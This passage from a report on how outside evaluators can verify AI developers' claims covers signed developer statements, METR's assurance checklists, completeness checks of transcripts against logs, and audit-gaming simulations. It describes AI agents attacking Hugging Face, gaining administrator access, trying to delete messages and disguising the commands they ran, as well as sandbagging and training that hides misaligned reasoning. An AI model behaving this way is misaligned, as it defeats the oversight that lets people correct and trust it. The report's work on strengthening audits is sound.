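The evaluator can test some settings from outside. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested whether services applied the chosen setting by sending each problem twice, once with high effort and once with low, in random order. If a service ignores the setting, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. High effort would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time, so as few as 14 requests can be enough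 to show that the setting has an effect.

In a controlled trial, every honest service passed, as did 3.7% of those that had secretly reduced reasoning effort. Six of seven commercial resellers failed for at least one model. The method needs no trusted reference, which suits an evaluator that doubts the developer. But it works only where more reasoning visibly improves the answers, which ruled out seven of the 27 models that Zhang and colleagues tried. A pass shows that the service treats the two requests differently, but it doesn't show that customers get the same amount of reasoning as the evaluator did.

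Settings that match on release day may later change. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, with automated checks to detect those changes. A fingerprint test that costs a few cents is cheap enough to run daily. With a 5% false-alarm rate, however, daily tests would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the evaluator should repeat a failed test before concluding that anything has changed.

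### Models the developer does not submit

A developer could pass every check in this section and still have a more dangerous model that it never mentioned. Each method compares the tested model with another copy or endpoint that the evaluator knows about, so none can show that Heron is the company's riskiest model. An unreleased research model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and an evaluator with a perfect proof about the model OpenAI was selling at the time would have learned nothing about the unreleased one. To learn that such a model exists, the evaluator has to rely on the developer's account or find traces of the model in the company's records.

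## Getting the developer to vouch for what cannot be checked

An evaluator may have no way to find out about an undisclosed model, or about some of what happened before the evaluation began. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Suppose Heron's developer rewarded it during training for reasoning that looked harmless. Heron may have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better, and an evaluator with only the finished model would see the same text that a well-behaved model produces. The training records might show whether this happened, but they are huge and closely guarded, so the evaluator often has only the developer's word.

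When an evaluator cannot check a fact, it can at least get a *developer statement*, a formal written assurance that the fact is true. Suppose the evaluator asks for "relevant incidents" and staff supply five out of six. Everything they supplied is true, and they can later say they thought the sixth was irrelevant. But if an executive has signed a statement that there were only five, the sixth incident makes that statement false. The developer then has to lie to mislead the evaluator, and a leak, a lawsuit or a later audit could expose the lie.

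In Dye's model, a silent developer gets the benefit of the doubt because readers cannot tell whether it has no result or is hiding one. A signed statement can also remove that benefit. If an executive signs a statement that nobody ran the deletion test, the developer can hide a bad result only by lying. A refusal to sign is also informative, though less so if the company's lawyers object to signing anything.

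### The letter that financial auditors require

Accountants have relied on such statements for decades. Near the end of an audit, the company's managers sign a *management representation letter*. Under ISA 580, the international auditing standard for these letters, they confirm that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and access, and that the accounts include every transaction. Under another standard, they also confirm that they have disclosed any fraud they know of or suspect. To cover the most recent weeks, they date the letter as close as possible to the auditor's report, but not after it.

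ISA 580 treats the letter as necessary but not sufficient evidence. If managers state that a warehouse holds 10,000 machines, the auditor still has to count them. If the count comes to 6,000, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust the managers' other statements. If the managers will not confirm that they supplied everything, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule without waiting for a law, by refusing to draw any conclusion that depends on a statement the developer won't sign.

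In the United States, the law also bars directors and officers of listed companies from making materially false or misleading statements to the company's financial auditor, or leaving out facts the auditor would need in order not to be misled. Facebook has had a similar duty to its privacy assessor since 2019. AI developers have no equally broad duty to the evaluators they invite.

### METR's assurance checklist

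METR first used a checklist of this kind in 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. It had AI software review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. This review would have been weak evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such signs out of its reasoning, so METR asked OpenAI about that and related matters. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Readers cannot judge how much confidence the answers deserved, because the public report omits the checklist's specific wording, as METR's Lucas Sato confirmed in an online comment.

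METR's report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is more open. In it, METR sets out each assumption it needed beside a summary of what OpenAI had told it. For three of the assumptions, METR also had some evidence of its own:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated, in summary | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, but called its evidence weak |
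| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | The abilities METR measured fitted the increase in computing power used for training | The results were in line with the trend across earlier models |
| OpenAI's own results agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's Codex harness did worse than METR's own |

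OpenAI also stated that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work, and that humans had some oversight of any security-critical tasks the model performed. METR could not confirm either point by testing the model, because both concern how OpenAI's staff use it. METR told readers that it had not verified any of the statements and had assumed they were true.

Some of the wording would let a developer leave out a lot. A technique that raised Heron's score by a third might not count as a "drastic" improvement, and "some" human oversight could mean that one person glances at a log each week. The published table also includes neither a signatory nor a description of how OpenAI's staff established the answers. OpenAI's original answers may have been more precise than METR's summaries, since METR mentions receiving further details.

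The practice continued with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims in a questionnaire from an earlier risk assessment. Updating saves time, but the evaluator should compare the old and new answers. If Heron's developer wrote in March that it never trains on the model's reasoning, and in June that it doesn't do so "intentionally", the evaluator should ask what happened in between.

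### What follow-up questions changed

In its summer 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed. It had asked Anthropic for assurances like those in the GPT-5 checklist and then followed up on them. In the full review, METR divides the non-public evidence it received into existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which showed METR what insiders saw as the report's weak points.

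One of METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical online post, explains that Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's chain of thought to the signal that steers training, seemingly because it had no clear policy on whether to avoid this. An executive could therefore have signed a false statement about Opus 4 in good faith. A single signature might not have exposed the problem, whereas METR's question did, probably because it made people compare what they each believed.

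The post also describes two later technical errors with the same effect. One affected a small number of training episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. The other went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. During that time, an honest employee could easily have assured an evaluator that training left the models' reasoning alone. An evaluator should therefore ask how the signatory knows, and in this case whether anyone had checked the training code and logs or only recalled the policy.

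METR's reviews in 2026 led to corrections of a different kind. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

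METR published its review of the original text together with an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the first. It did much the same with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, reviewing one version dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March. It listed the differences between its two reviews and promised a further review if the final text changed in ways that affected its opinions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), even the March version would have benefited from more analysis in places. By publishing both reviews, METR let readers see how good the developer's account was before an outsider examined it. If readers see only the corrected version, they will overestimate how far they can trust the developer's next report, which an outsider may not review.

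Follow-up has limits against a dishonest developer. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the process. Even in interviews, a developer can keep the interviewees' stories consistent by picking who is interviewed and preparing them together.

### A weak statement and a strong one

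Suppose the evaluator asks Heron's developer whether the model has deleted files without permission. The developer might offer this:

> To the best of our knowledge, Heron has not been involved in any significant file-deletion incidents.
>
> *The Heron safety team*

The dozen deletions in February would not clearly make this false. Staff could say that none was significant, that the deletions involved an earlier checkpoint and not "Heron", or that whoever wrote the statement had not heard of them. A better version would take longer to prepare:

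> Between 1 January and 15 April 2026, no version of Heron, including internal checkpoints and versions under other names, deleted or overwrote a file without permission on any system that the company owns or rents, except in the cases listed in Annex A. "Without permission" means that neither the user's instructions nor the settings of the task allowed it.
>
> From 13 to 16 April, the monitoring team ran the search described in Annex B on all stored transcripts and read every transcript that it flagged. I also asked the head of each team that uses Heron whether they knew of other cases. The search did not cover the robotics team's servers, which keep no transcripts.
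>
> If I learn before the evaluator publishes its report that any of this is wrong or out of date, I will correct it in writing within two working days.
>
> *[Name], Vice President for Safety, 17 April 2026*

The statement is now false unless Annex A lists the February deletions. Because the dates are fixed, the developer cannot choose a period that starts in March, after it had fixed the fault. "Overwrote" covers runs that a search for "delete" would miss. The evaluator can read the search in Annex B, rerun it on a sample and suggest better terms. The exception for the robotics team is also useful because it shows the evaluator where to ask next.

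The search also makes it harder to use "to the best of our knowledge" as a loophole. Someone who has asked nobody can truthfully claim to know of no incidents. Auditors accept the phrase from managers only if they are satisfied that the managers are in a position to know. A named executive who must describe the search has a reason to make sure it happened and to ask awkward questions before signing.

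Developers may object that no one can vouch for every system in a large company. That is a fair objection to a statement with no exceptions, which careful executives would refuse to sign and others would sign without checking. The evaluator should welcome specific exceptions and push back on vague ones, such as "other than immaterial events". It should also ask for separate statements on only the few facts that its conclusion depends on most, because if it asks for 60, someone in the legal department will probably write all the answers.

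### What a false answer costs

How much a statement is worth depends partly on what happens to a developer that signs a false one. Three laws on advanced AI models include fines for false information:

| Law | What it prohibits | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, whether intentionally or through negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
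| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model, or about how the developer manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

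The European rule is the only one of the three that expressly covers incomplete answers, but it protects the Commission, not private evaluators. A developer that misled an evaluator would break the rule only if it gave the Commission the same answer on request. SB 53 does not specify who a false statement must be made to, so it could plausibly cover one made to an evaluator. But it defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A lie about whether Heron deletes customers' files would probably fall outside that definition.

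A short calculation shows how far these fines might deter a developer. Let *G* be what the developer gains from a false statement, *q* the chance that someone exposes it and a penalty follows, and *F* the penalty. A developer that cares only about money does better by lying if

G > q × F

Suppose that admitting to an incident would delay Heron's release by a month and cost the developer, whose annual turnover is $10 billion, $20 million. The largest possible European fine would then be $300 million.

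| Penalty if exposed | Expected penalty at q = 5% | Expected penalty at q = 10% | Lying stops paying when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California) | $50,000 | $100,000 | Never |
| $300 million (EU maximum) | $15 million | $30 million | 6.7% |
| $1 million fine and $250 million in lost business | $12.6 million | $25.1 million | 8.0% |

California's fine for one violation would not deter this developer even if exposure were certain. Losing customers could, but only if they heard about the lie and cared. The European fine could too, although the Commission may impose much less than the maximum. Evaluators can do little about *F*, but they can raise *q*. Precise wording helps, since a single transcript can disprove the strong statement above but even a dozen would not disprove the weak one. Checking whether the developer's records are complete helps more.

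Naming a signatory gives that person a reason not to sign a false statement. The company would gain the $20 million, while the vice president who signed would risk a career and perhaps a lawsuit for a small share of it. A contract can add further penalties by making the statement a binding term and letting the evaluator withdraw its report and publish the reason if the statement proves false. Publishing the statement also helps, because customers or investors who relied on it may then have legal claims of their own.

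### What staff say, and who may repeat it

Employees can expose a false statement, or tell the evaluator something that no executive would sign. Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI covers both official statements and conversations with staff. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

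The rule's purpose is reasonable, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a company should not have to answer in public for every remark. The rule also gives the evaluator a reason to look for better evidence. If an engineer mentions a bad result on the deletion test, the evaluator can look for that run in the computing log and may no longer need to rely on the engineer.

But some facts exist only in people's memories, such as a manager's spoken instruction not to run a test. The developer can keep the details of such a fact out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Readers will learn that OpenAI refused, but may not learn what it refused to confirm. They can draw a conclusion from the refusal only if refusals are rare, because a company that declined every request by policy would reveal nothing by declining one more. Apollo's reports would therefore be more useful if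 they gave the number of requests as well as refusals.

Asking for confirmation can also expose the source. If only two engineers knew about the manager's instruction, the company will know from the request that one of them talked. An evaluator can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by first asking several people the same question or by including the point in a longer list of requests. A dispute at OpenAI that autumn gave employees reason to think about the risk.

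In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for the outside investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

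OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

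The three published a letter on 8 October denying any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting and had not revoked it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

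Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. Korbak may have broken a rule about confidential information while trying to give METR an accurate picture, since the two sides may have understood his job differently. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The November agreements gave evaluators less access than Sam Altman had promised in September, but nothing public connects this to the dismissals.

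Whichever account is right, the effect on other employees matters to an evaluator. An OpenAI employee who read that METR's main contact had lost his job, and could not find out which rule he had broken, would have good reason to say less to the next evaluator. That could distort an assessment even if the developer did not intend it.

The law gives such employees only partial protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators among those recipients. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026, mainly for reports within the company or to the authorities. An engineer who wants to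 disclose the missing deletion test may therefore be safer telling a regulator than an evaluator.

The access agreement can fill part of this gap. Before the work starts, the developer should tell its staff in writing what they may share with the evaluator, and that answering the evaluator's questions honestly does not breach confidentiality. The evaluator should also be free to report that the developer removed one of the evaluator's main contacts during the assessment. The developer could still dismiss a contact for an unrelated reason, real or invented, but it would have to expect the evaluator to mention the timing.

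## Testing whether the records supplied are complete

Once a vice president has signed a statement that Annex A lists every file Heron deleted without permission, the evaluator has a specific claim to test. The evaluator needs a *completeness check*, a test of whether any records the developer should have supplied are missing, because nobody can tell from Annex A alone what was left off it.

### Which direction to check in

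Financial auditors choose the direction of a check based on the error they are looking for. They test whether recorded sales happened by starting from entries in the accounts and looking for outside evidence of each sale. They test whether a company has left out some of its debts by starting from evidence outside the accounts, such as deliveries to its warehouse, and looking for the matching entries. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's auditing standards board, describes both directions.

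An evaluator needs to check transcripts against the computing log to see whether they are genuine, and the log against the transcripts to see whether any are missing. Suppose the model Heron ran 700 times in March and the developer supplies 500 transcripts. If the evaluator picks 50 of them and finds each run in the log, it learns that those 50 are genuine, but it would have got the same result if the developer had withheld nothing. If it instead picks 50 runs at random from the log and looks for their transcripts, the chance that it finds all 50 is less than one in ten million.

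*Audit Monitoring Review*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, lists mistakes made by professional auditors. One is to test whether a company's recorded debts are complete by checking them against invoices, which shows only that those debts are valid. ACCA suggests looking at payments made after the accounting date. If a company pays in January for goods it received in December, the December accounts should include the debt.

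An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill says auditors can write to suppliers, including those the company says it owes little or nothing. An AI evaluator could similarly question the teams that reported no incidents. ACCA recommends watching the client log in to its online bank, in case it has accounts it never mentioned. Similarly, watching an engineer open the internal list of available models could reveal an undisclosed model.

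A completeness check is only as reliable as the trace it starts from. According to the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Most traces of an AI model's activity are inside the developer, so the next best starting point is a trace that software creates automatically and that the staff who selected the records cannot easily edit.

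### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could check for missing transcripts by using messages that the agents had left for one another in a store on one of OpenAI's servers. Each message should have had a matching action in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so the investigators could start from a message and look for that transcript.

On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, excluding fragments of files. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their authors in the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15, so a failed search does not prove that a transcript is missing.

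Fifteen messages are also too few for a good estimate. Finding three of 15 is consistent with a true share from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. With 300 messages, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. The 30% coverage mentioned earlier is slightly higher because it allows for authors that the search probably missed.

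For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler selection rule. It searched for every transcript from the hacking exercises of 7–13 July that contained the name of the message store followed by "zz", which the agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. This rule leaves staff little room for judgment, and an outsider can understand it and ask for changes.

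The investigators then drew another 100 messages from those dates and had AI agents search every transcript for the authors:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the author but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Most of the six messages came from a period missing from the author's transcript, either because the transcript stopped too early or because a reset of the agent's software environment had wiped that part. The published breakdown of these cases adds up to seven, so it probably contains a small error. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity fits these figures.

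A sample of 100 leaves some doubt about both conclusions. When 93 searches out of 100 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. With one author missing, the investigators could be 95% confident that agents outside the dataset wrote less than 4.7% of the messages, which only just supports the figure of "over 95%".

If every search had succeeded, the calculation would be the same as for the 3,000 random transcripts of Heron. When 2.95% of messages have no author in the transcripts, the chance that 100 random searches all succeed is 0.9705^100, or about 5%. An evaluator whose 100 random searches all succeed can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 3% of all messages have no author in the transcripts.

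These are shares of messages, not of agents. A busy agent wrote hundreds of the more than 60,000 messages, but a quiet one may have written only one, which the test would almost certainly miss. An agent that only read the board wrote no messages, so it could never appear in the sample. An evaluator who wants to know whether any single agent did something much worse should sample runs from a computing log instead.

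The test also covers only the message store that OpenAI supplied. Messages sent any other way could not be sampled, so even 100 successes would be no evidence about them. The agents used other channels, including files on outside services and Hugging Face datasets. Their first message board was elsewhere and started about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimated that the main store held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through that server. This was consistent with the investigators' understanding, but they did not check the estimate carefully.

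Another reason for caution is that OpenAI's search for transcripts and the investigators' test both relied on the same store. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the store would be missing from both the 1,196 transcripts and the sample of messages, yet the test would still give a nearly perfect result. The first 285 transcripts fill part of this gap, because OpenAI also searched for other signs of the break-in when choosing them.

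The records may also be missing deleted messages. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran the store, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, so they could not rule out later deletions.

A trace that started from records held outside OpenAI would avoid some of these problems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. An investigator with access to that log could sample 100 of the actions and look for the agents responsible, whether or not they had used the message board.

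### Sampling the files that the developer held back

Lawyers have a similar problem in US lawsuits, where each side must make a reasonable search for relevant documents and hand them over, but neither can see what the other did not hand over. They measure the result by *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Roitblat (2021) explains in *FOMO* that a search with 80% recall has missed 20% of the relevant documents.

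An evaluator can estimate recall by reading a random sample of what the developer held back. Suppose Heron's developer supplies 400 relevant files and sets aside 10,000 others as irrelevant. The evaluator draws 300 of the 10,000, reads them at the developer's office, and decides that three are relevant after all. That is 1% of the sample, so the developer probably missed about 1% of the 10,000, or 100 files:

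recall = 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 80%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only three files. The true number of missed files could plausibly be from about 20 to 290, which puts recall between 58% and 95%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a 2021 critique, accuses people who sell and promote search methods of having "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall.

Part of the confusion comes from quoting a margin of error for the share of unread documents that are relevant, rather than for recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give that share to within two percentage points. For Heron's 10,000 files, an error of two percentage points is 200 files, half as many as the developer supplied. The error is smaller when relevant files are rare. If 1% of the 2,399 were relevant,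 the developer would have missed between about 60 and 140 files, and recall would be between 74% and 87%. The evaluator would have to read eight times as many files to get this narrower range.

Recall also gives every file equal weight. Roitblat asks whether the documents a search missed are worth the burden of finding them. In a lawsuit, the missed documents may often repeat what the other side already has, but an evaluator looking for a single serious incident cannot assume that. The evaluator should check the three files it found for clues to where the rest might be. If all three came from the robotics team, the next search should start there.

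As with the message store, the sample covers only what the developer admits to having, in this case 10,000 files. The evaluator has to draw the sample itself, at random, as it does with transcripts. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors who select items for a particular characteristic may not project the results onto the remaining items, even though they made the selection themselves.

The court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) required the parties to cooperate in good faith on searches, recall and validation, and to take disputes to a special master, a court-appointed official. An AI evaluator usually has nobody to settle disputes, so it should agree on the sample size with the developer before the developer starts searching.

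### Comparing two lists of incidents

Sometimes an evaluator can estimate how much is missing without seeing any withheld files. Suppose the developer's monitoring system has flagged 40 incidents involving Heron, while staff have separately reported 25, and 20 incidents are on both lists. The staff caught 20 of the 40 incidents that the monitoring system flagged, which is half. If they also caught half of all incidents, then their 25 reports are half of the total:

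40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50

The two lists contain 45 different incidents between them, so about five more are probably on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. With lists of this size, chance alone could move the estimate by about six either way.

A bigger danger is that both lists omit the same cases. The formula assumes that being on one list does not affect an incident's chance of being on the other. Suppose 30 more incidents happened on the robotics team's servers, which the monitoring system does not cover, and the team never reports anything. The true total would then be 80, but the lists and the estimate would stay the same. The estimate is also too low if both lists include the dramatic incidents but omit minor ones that nobody noticed.

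Lists compiled by searching for different things cause the opposite error, an overestimate. The first search of OpenAI's transcripts was for several signs of a break-in, and the second was only for use of the message store. About 180 transcripts must have been in both the set of 285 and the set of 1,196. From those figures, the formula would give a total of about 1,900 relevant transcripts, although the message test suggested that the investigators' 1,300 covered nearly all the activity on the board.

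An evaluator should choose lists that cover the same kind of incident but are likely to miss incidents for different reasons, such as automated alerts and customer complaints. Using more lists also helps. If many incidents appear on only one of five lists, there are probably others that appear on none. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related estimate to document searches to decide when reviewers can stop. The cautious version uses the estimate's 95% confidence interval instead of its single best figure, and it did well in simulations. An AI evaluator could keep looking until even a pessimistic estimate of the number of missing incidents is low enough.

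### Other ways to find gaps

Several other checks are possible, though AI evaluators have hardly begun to use them:

| Check | Use in AI so far | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Look for gaps in numbered records | The Hugging Face investigators checked files that agents had split into numbered pieces | Auditors check numbered invoices |
| Compare computing bills with declared runs | A proposal | Auditors compare suppliers' statements with a company's accounts |
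| Keep logs that nobody can quietly edit | A proposal for agents' transcripts | Public logs record the security certificates of websites |
| Request records at short notice | The Hugging Face investigators chose 20 actions for OpenAI to look up | Auditors make unannounced visits |

**Numbered records.** If software numbers every run of Heron in order, and the developer supplies runs 4,111, 4,112 and 4,114, the evaluator can ask for 4,113. The omission may be innocent, since runs often crash. Software has to assign the numbers, because staff could number only the runs they meant to keep. A register of planned tests works similarly, since the evaluator can see which tests have no results.

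The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared more than 5,800 files in pieces, and they often labelled each piece with its number and the total. Wijk and colleagues compared these totals with the number of pieces they had. The numbers matched in the vast majority of cases. Some exceptions came from misread labels, and in others the agent seemed to have stopped partway through.

**Computing bills.** Every run uses processor time, so the declared runs should add up to roughly the total the developer paid for. Suppose the bills for April show 2 million GPU-hours and the declared runs account for 1.9 million. The remaining 100,000 could be a large undeclared training run, or idle machines and crashed jobs. The evaluator needs figures from other months to know how large a gap is normal.

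This method is much better at finding hidden models than hidden tests. If the unexplained GPU-hours usually vary by 20,000 from month to month, and the deletion test takes 50, staff could run the test 400 times without making the total look unusual. A bill from an outside cloud company is better evidence than a figure from the developer's own data centre. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see confidential information, including how computing power is allocated. They think the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

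In an append-only log, people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving a sign. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone deletes the entry for 14 February, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Staff could recalculate all the later hashes to cover this up, so the developer should send the evaluator the latest hash every day. A rewritten log would then not match the hashes the evaluator holds.

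A critique of the evidence in the Hugging Face case, *the agents used better integrity primitives*, proposes this kind of log for AI agents. Software outside an agent's control would sign and date a record of each action the agent took, and a reset would no longer erase that record. Some of the agents had begun to sign their own messages so that others could tell who had written them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. The critique points out that the investigators' transcripts had no such protection, although agents had found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

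Even a perfect log would have no entry for a run on a machine outside the logging system. Evaluators also need to make sure that ordinary records are kept long enough to check. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015) warns that some electronic information may be impossible to recover after a certain time, so auditors may need to ask a company to keep it. If Heron's developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, an evaluator who asks for February's in April will be too late. The evaluator should ask the developer to suspend deletion as soon as they start discussing an assessment.

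Evaluators can request some records at short notice, so that staff have little time to tidy them first. The AUASB's guidance suggests that auditors make some checks unpredictable and carry some out unannounced, particularly where they suspect fraud. An AI evaluator might name 20 runs in the morning and ask for their full records by the end of the day. It should first find out how long retrieval normally takes, so that it doesn't mistake a slow system for evasion by the developer.

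OpenAI told the Hugging Face investigators that it could not recover the time of every action in the transcripts with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves, then chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the correct times. Their estimates were accurate to within seconds for half of these and to within a few minutes for the rest. A developer that lacks the resources to supply every record can often supply 20, and if the evaluator picks them at random, they are also evidence about the records not supplied.

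### A simulation of companies that game their audits

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) used a simulation to test how much it matters that a company cannot predict its audits, which is hard to measure in practice. In each of 12 rounds, a company reports a figure between 0 and 1 to an auditor. For Heron's developer, this might be the share of tasks in which Heron respects its permissions. The true figure drifts slightly at random. The company also chooses whether to base its report on 1,000 cases or 100.

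In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true figure, *m*, and raises an alarm if the reported figure, *r*, is too far from it:

|r − m| > 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of cases, and the right-hand side is the error that chance could plausibly cause. Burnat and Davidson compared five audit policies:

- a single audit
- an audit every third round
- audits in four randomly chosen rounds
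- an audit every third round, with an alarm for any report based on fewer than 500 cases
- two scheduled audits, with an audit in every later round once a gap exceeds 0.04

They tried these against five ways of gaming the reports and averaged the results over 30 simulations. In the averages below, undetected gaming counts as 12 rounds.

| What the company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to every report | Every policy detected it, after 1.3 to 5 rounds on average |
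| Reports the highest of five noisy estimates | Audits every third round detected it after 2.7 rounds on average |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | Audits every third round took 6.4 rounds on average |
| Adds 0.05 and uses only 100 cases when the true figure is low | Only the policy with a minimum number of cases detected it |
| Adds 0.05 only in rounds without a scheduled audit | No policy detected it |

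A company can hide an exaggerated figure by supplying fewer cases, because the auditor allows a larger error when the sample is small. When the reported figure is 0.5, the auditor allows an error of 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100, so an exaggeration of 0.05 goes unchallenged if the company supplies only 100. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the trick at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100. An evaluator who receives unusually few transcripts should ask why before accepting that the results are within the margin of error.

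In the last row, the company knew the dates of the audits. Burnat and Davidson then kept the four random dates secret and tried two simple responses, in which the company either exaggerated in every round or guessed the dates and reported honestly on those. The auditor caught the company in all 30 simulations both times, after an average of 1.3 rounds when it always exaggerated and 2.1 when it guessed. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so a company will almost never guess all four dates correctly.

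Burnat and Davidson chose settings that would make these tricks work, rather than fitting them to any real company's behaviour. Their simulated companies face no penalties and do not learn from being caught. The auditor always learns the true figure in the rounds it audits, an advantage that AI evaluators lack. An evaluator who arrives unannounced to ask about February will see only the transcripts that staff can find or choose to hand over, and still needs the computing log to know how many there should be.

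## Reporting what was not seen

After checking for gaps, an evaluator has to describe them to readers, most of whom will see only the report. "We found no evidence that Heron deletes files without permission" is true whether the evaluator read 3,000 random transcripts and found no such deletions or the developer supplied no transcripts. Only the first case is reassuring, and readers cannot tell from the sentence which case applies. Financial auditors avoid this ambiguity by using a few standard opinions.

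### How auditors report missing evidence

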